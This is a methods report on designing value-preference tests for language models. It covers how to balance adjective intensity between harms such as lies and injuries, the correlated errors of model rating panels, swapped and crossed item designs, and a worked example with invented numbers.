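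Held-out items don't help either if they are more lies and injuries, because the same values affect the model's ratings of them. Items unrelated to the value under test can help. For example, the builder could ask the model to rate "bad weather" and "terrible weather", and use the difference as the strength that *terrible* adds over *bad* in any description. The model's aversion to lying shouldn't affect its ratings of the weather. But as explained earlier, an adjective's strength can depend on its noun, so the difference may not be the same for lies.

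A builder who has measured *b* and *c* can also correct the result by dividing it by 1 − *bc*. When *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, as in the example, this turns the measured 0.6 back into 1.0. If *c* is uncertain by ±0.1, the corrected value could be between 0.88 and 1.15, which many builders could accept. If *c* is 1.0 with the same uncertainty, the measured difference is only 0.2 and the corrected value could be between 0.71 and 1.67. Without correction, the test loses less than a tenth of the true difference only if *c* is below 0.125.

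## How can items be balanced without relying on the tested model's own ratings?

A test builder can get ratings from other models or from people, or can choose a design in which differences in wording cancel out. Other models are good enough to narrow a pool of candidates, but adding more of them helps little because they tend to make the same errors. Swapping adjectives between the options cancels most of the adjectives' effect without any ratings. The builder still needs people to judge whether a particular lie and a particular injury are equally serious.

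### Other models make similar errors

When ten people rate a phrase, their individual quirks mostly cancel in the average. Ten models' errors would cancel too if they were unrelated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' errors are related, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

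| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Extra agreement if the models share a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

Choosing raters from different companies removes only a small part of the overlap in their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies.

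*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same pattern in a small exploratory comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50 to 71 per cent of the time. Chance would produce 27 to 38 per cent, given how often each model chose each letter. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and one of the three was not statistically significant.

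Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), at least 36 of 37 models gave the same wrong answer to seven questions, and six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option. But such cases were rare, and every pair of models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

These studies mostly concern questions with right answers, and intensity ratings have none. Here, a model's error is the difference between its rating and the average rating of the people the builder wants to represent. Two models' errors correlate if the models overrate and underrate the same phrases. We can't infer the size of that correlation from the percentages above, but they give us a reason to expect one.

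Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale of 1 to 10, and rated 450 of the combinations by hand. The models' deviations from the hand ratings correlated at about .65 for models from different companies, and the correlation was not significantly different for models from the same company. The .65 probably overstates how closely the models' errors are related, because any error in a hand rating appears in every model's deviation. If the hand ratings' errors were as large as the models', the deviations would correlate at .5 even for models with unrelated errors.

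*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on subjective ratings. It compared five models with three human raters per item on answers in eight Indian languages. For ratings of how acceptable the language was, two models' scores correlated .36, as did two people's, but a model's and a person's correlated only .21. The models therefore shared a pattern of ratings that partly differed from people's, and averaging more models brought the scores closer to that pattern. On a scale with requirements that raters could check, a model's and a person's scores correlated .42, close to the .47 between two people.

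Models' ratings can be close to people's for some kinds of wording. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a panel of models rated how confident statements sounded, and its scores correlated about .85 with people's. Confidence, like intensity, is a matter of degree, so this result supports using a panel for screening, though it doesn't show that a panel can match phrases of similar strength.

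### How much does a panel of models add?

Suppose each rater's error has a variance of 1, and any two raters' errors correlate at *p*. The average of *n* raters then has an error variance of

[*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*p*] / *n*² = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*

The first part, *p*, is the error the raters share, and adding raters never reduces it. If ten models' errors correlate at .6, the variance is .6 + .4/10, or .64. About 1.6 independent models (1/.64) would give the same variance. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so ten models reduce it by only a fifth. Even an unlimited number of such models would do no better than about 1.7 independent ones (1/.6).

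The correlation of .6 is an assumption, since no published study seems to have measured it for word intensity. Several have measured it for other judgements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) had them check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers.

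| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | .39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | .36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | .56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: those three and three Gemini models | .44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: those six and five small open-weight models | .19 | 3.8 |

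In Kohli's panel, the first five models provided about 90 per cent of the benefit. Mixing strong and weak models helped most in the last row, because the two groups made different errors. But a panel equivalent to more independent models isn't always more accurate. The 11 models' majority vote was right on 91.5 per cent of the pairs, while the three models in the third row reached 93.3 per cent. A builder should compare the panel's average with some human ratings rather than rely on the number of models.

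Human raters don't have this problem if the builder draws them at random from the target population. Their deviations from that population's average, which is the target, are then unrelated, so ten people count as ten independent raters. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared models' answers with the spread of human answers on three sets of language questions. Thirty-two models together came about as close to the human spread as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings tracked the group average about as well as two people's did, and averaging several model raters helped only modestly.

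Averaging ratings from a panel of models removes much of what is peculiar to any one of them. If the models' idiosyncrasies were unrelated, averaging ten models would reduce the idiosyncrasy that Kriegmair and Wulff found in arousal ratings from 22.6 to about 2.3 per cent of the original variance. It would not remove any deviation from human ratings that all ten shared.

The developers of the panel's models may also have trained them to have values similar to the tested model's. In that case, matching on the panel's ratings can hide nearly as much of a value as self-norming does. Leaving the tested model and its close relatives out of the panel is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence.

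### Swapping the adjectives

The simplest way to stop an adjective from deciding the result is to give each harm both adjectives in turn. One version of the item offers "a terrible lie" and "a bad injury", and the other offers "a bad lie" and "a terrible injury". In the example at the start of this report, the model gave injuries one point more weight than lies, and *terrible* added two points more than *bad*. With the same victim in both options, the preference for preventing the lie is

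terrible lie, bad injury: −1 + 2 = +1

bad lie, terrible injury: −1 − 2 = −3

The average is −1, which is the difference the test is meant to measure. Half the difference between the versions is 2, which is the effect of the adjective. The builder gets both numbers without collecting any ratings.

The builder should convert each percentage to log-odds before averaging. If these points are log-odds from the Bradley–Terry model, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], the tested model prevents the lie in 73 per cent of trials with the first version and 5 per cent with the second. Averaging the percentages gives 39 per cent, which corresponds to a preference of only −0.45.

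If the model always prevents whichever harm is described as *terrible*, the log-odds are infinite and the test shows only that the adjective outweighs any preference between lies and injuries. Milder contrasts, such as *bad* versus *awful*, may then be more informative.

The order of the options also needs to be balanced. In one of Ding's checks, two GPT models chose option D only about 15 per cent of the time, whichever answer was there, compared with the 25 per cent expected from an even spread. Showing each version in both orders turns one pair of harms into four prompts.

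Swapping doesn't cancel everything if the adjective and noun interact. Suppose the preference is −1 when both harms are "bad", and *terrible* adds one point to a lie but three to an injury. The preference is then −1 + 1 = 0 when only the lie is "terrible" and −1 − 3 = −4 when only the injury is, with an average of −2. That is halfway between the preference when both are "bad" (−1) and when both are "terrible" (−1 + 1 − 3 = −3). The average is still meaningful, but it depends on which adjectives the builder chose.

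Such interactions occur in people's ratings. In *The emotion potential of simple sentences*, Lüdtke and Jacobs (2015) combined positive and negative nouns with positive and negative adjectives, as in "The grandpa is lonely". The noun and adjective interacted, and negative adjectives dominated the ratings. If valences simply added, "The mother is bad" would be rated roughly neutral. The interaction could be weaker in a test of harms, where most items contain only negative words rather than a mix of positive and negative ones.

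Swapping the adjectives also can't show whether the harms are equally serious. Both versions of the item could compare a trivial lie with a grave injury. The adjectives' effects would cancel out, but we would still learn little about how the model values honesty from its preference for preventing the injury.

### Crossing several strengths

A crossed design extends the swap by combining every strength of one harm with every strength of the other. Suppose *awful* adds one point more than *bad*, and *terrible* adds two, for both lies and injuries. If the model again gives injuries one point more weight, its preferences for preventing the lie are:

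| | Bad injury | Awful injury | Terrible injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad lie | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Awful lie | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Terrible lie | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Moving down a column shows how much a stronger adjective adds to the lie, and moving along a row shows how much it adds to the injury. If the steps for lies were half as large as those for injuries, the builder would know that the adjective's effect depends on the noun. A single swap can't show this because it produces only two numbers, and the builder has already used both to estimate the preference and the adjective's effect.

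If the builder also has human ratings of the phrases, the analysis can fit

log-odds of preventing the lie = *v* + *b* × (lie's rating − injury's rating)

Here *b* is the effect of one point of intensity, and *v* is the model's preference when people find the two phrases equally strong. No two phrases have to match exactly in intensity, because the analysis uses the whole range of differences. But random error in the ratings makes *b* too small, as in any such correction, so the design works best when the average lie and the average injury have similar ratings. Testing nine combinations in both orders also takes 18 prompts per pair of harms instead of four.

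### A worked procedure

The following procedure combines these methods for a test of whether a model would rather prevent lies or injuries. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Screen with a panel.** The builder writes 300 lies and 300 injuries, each with *bad* and with *terrible*. Five models, none from the tested model's developer, rate all 1,200 phrases from 1 to 7. The builder drops the most and least severe harms and keeps 60 lies and 60 injuries with similar average ratings.
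2. **Have people rate the final phrases.** Each of the remaining 240 phrases gets 24 human ratings, in exactly the wording the test will use. Nobody rates the same harm with both adjectives, since seeing both could exaggerate the contrast.
3. **Match on the human ratings.** The builder pairs a lie with an injury if the average of the lie's two ratings is within 0.1 of the injury's average. This produces 40 pairs. New raters then check the chosen phrases, for the reasons given earlier.
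4. **Swap the adjectives.** The tested model sees both versions of every pair, with the options in both orders.
5. **Record the tested model's ratings.** The model rates all 240 phrases in separate prompts. The builder does this after fixing the 40 pairs and drops none of them because of the answers.
6. **Repeat the analysis.** From the same 120 harms, the builder makes a second set of 40 pairs that match on the tested model's ratings, then runs the test again.

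Step 3 matches averages because swapping the adjectives produces two pairs of phrases, and the differences in strength must cancel across both. Suppose people rate the bad lies 4.0 and the terrible lies 5.4, and the bad injuries 4.1 and the terrible injuries 5.3. Each kind of harm averages 4.7. A terrible lie is 1.3 points stronger than a bad injury, and a bad lie is 1.3 points weaker than a terrible injury, so the differences cancel even though *terrible* adds slightly more to lies than to injuries. If the builder had instead matched "a terrible lie" with "a bad injury", swapping the adjectives would have made the second version badly unbalanced.

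The tested model's choices come out as follows:

| Pairs matched on | Prevents the terrible lie over the bad injury | Prevents the bad lie over the terrible injury | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 62% | 11% | −0.80 |
| Tested model's ratings | 75% | 18% | −0.21 |

On the pairs matched by human ratings, the model prefers to prevent injuries. Half the difference in log-odds between the versions is 1.29 for 1.3 points of human-rated intensity, or about 1.0 per point. Most of this preference disappears on the pairs matched by the model's own ratings.

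### Reading the two analyses

In this example, the model rated the human-matched injuries 0.6 points higher than the lies, on average. Two explanations fit the results equally well.

The model may represent these injuries as 0.6 points stronger than people do. If each point is worth 1.0, this difference accounts for 0.6 of the 0.80, so the model's real preference is about −0.2 and the human-matched test exaggerated it.

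Alternatively, the model may represent intensity as people do but rate injuries higher because it is more averse to them. The real preference is then −0.8, and matching on the model's ratings removed three-quarters of it. (In the notation used earlier for self-norming, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.75, so 1 − *bc* is 0.25.)

More trials on the same pairs can't distinguish between these explanations. The builder needs to run one of the direct checks, described earlier, of whether the model's values affect its ratings. Until then, the builder should report a range from −0.8 to −0.2. Both ends indicate a preference for preventing injuries, so the direction of the preference is better supported than its size.

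Other combinations of results need different readings:

| Human-matched pairs | Pairs matched on the model's ratings | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | Preference of similar size | The source of the ratings makes little difference |
| Clear preference | None | Either wording produced the preference or self-norming hid it |
| None | Clear preference | Either a difference in wording hid the preference or the model's values distorted its ratings |
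| Clear preference | The opposite preference | No conclusion about the value without further checks |

Agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence unless they could have disagreed. If the tested model rates words by predicting what people would say, its ratings will be close to theirs, and the two sets will contain nearly the same pairs. The results will then agree even if the strengths that affect the model's choices are quite different from the ratings. In that case, a scale inferred from the model's choices between adjectives for the same harm would be a better check. The two analyses can also agree because people's values and the model's have distorted the ratings in the same direction.

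The builder should test the difference between the two results directly. Finding that one is statistically significant and the other isn't doesn't show that they differ.

The margins of error should reflect the number of pairs, not the number of answers. Twenty answers to each of 40 pairs make 800 answers, but they cover only 40 pairs of harms. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of chatbot responses that ten models had judged, and tested whether the models preferred one kind of response. They found a significant result in 79 per cent of the draws when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52 per cent when they treated each pair as one observation.

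A report on such a test should let readers repeat the matching and check whether it affected the result. It should include:

- every phrase, every prompt and the order of the options
- the models in the screening panel, and how closely their average agreed with people's ratings of the final phrases
- who the human raters were, what the instructions asked, how many people rated each phrase, and the reliability within each kind of harm
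- the matching rule, and how many items the builder dropped at each stage
- the remaining gap in intensity according to the new raters, with its margin of error
- the tested model's choices for each swapped version, as well as the average
- the tested model's rating of every phrase, and when the builder collected it
- the results on both sets of pairs, how many pairs the sets share, and the difference between the results with its margin of error
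- which analysis the builder had chosen as the main one before seeing any choices
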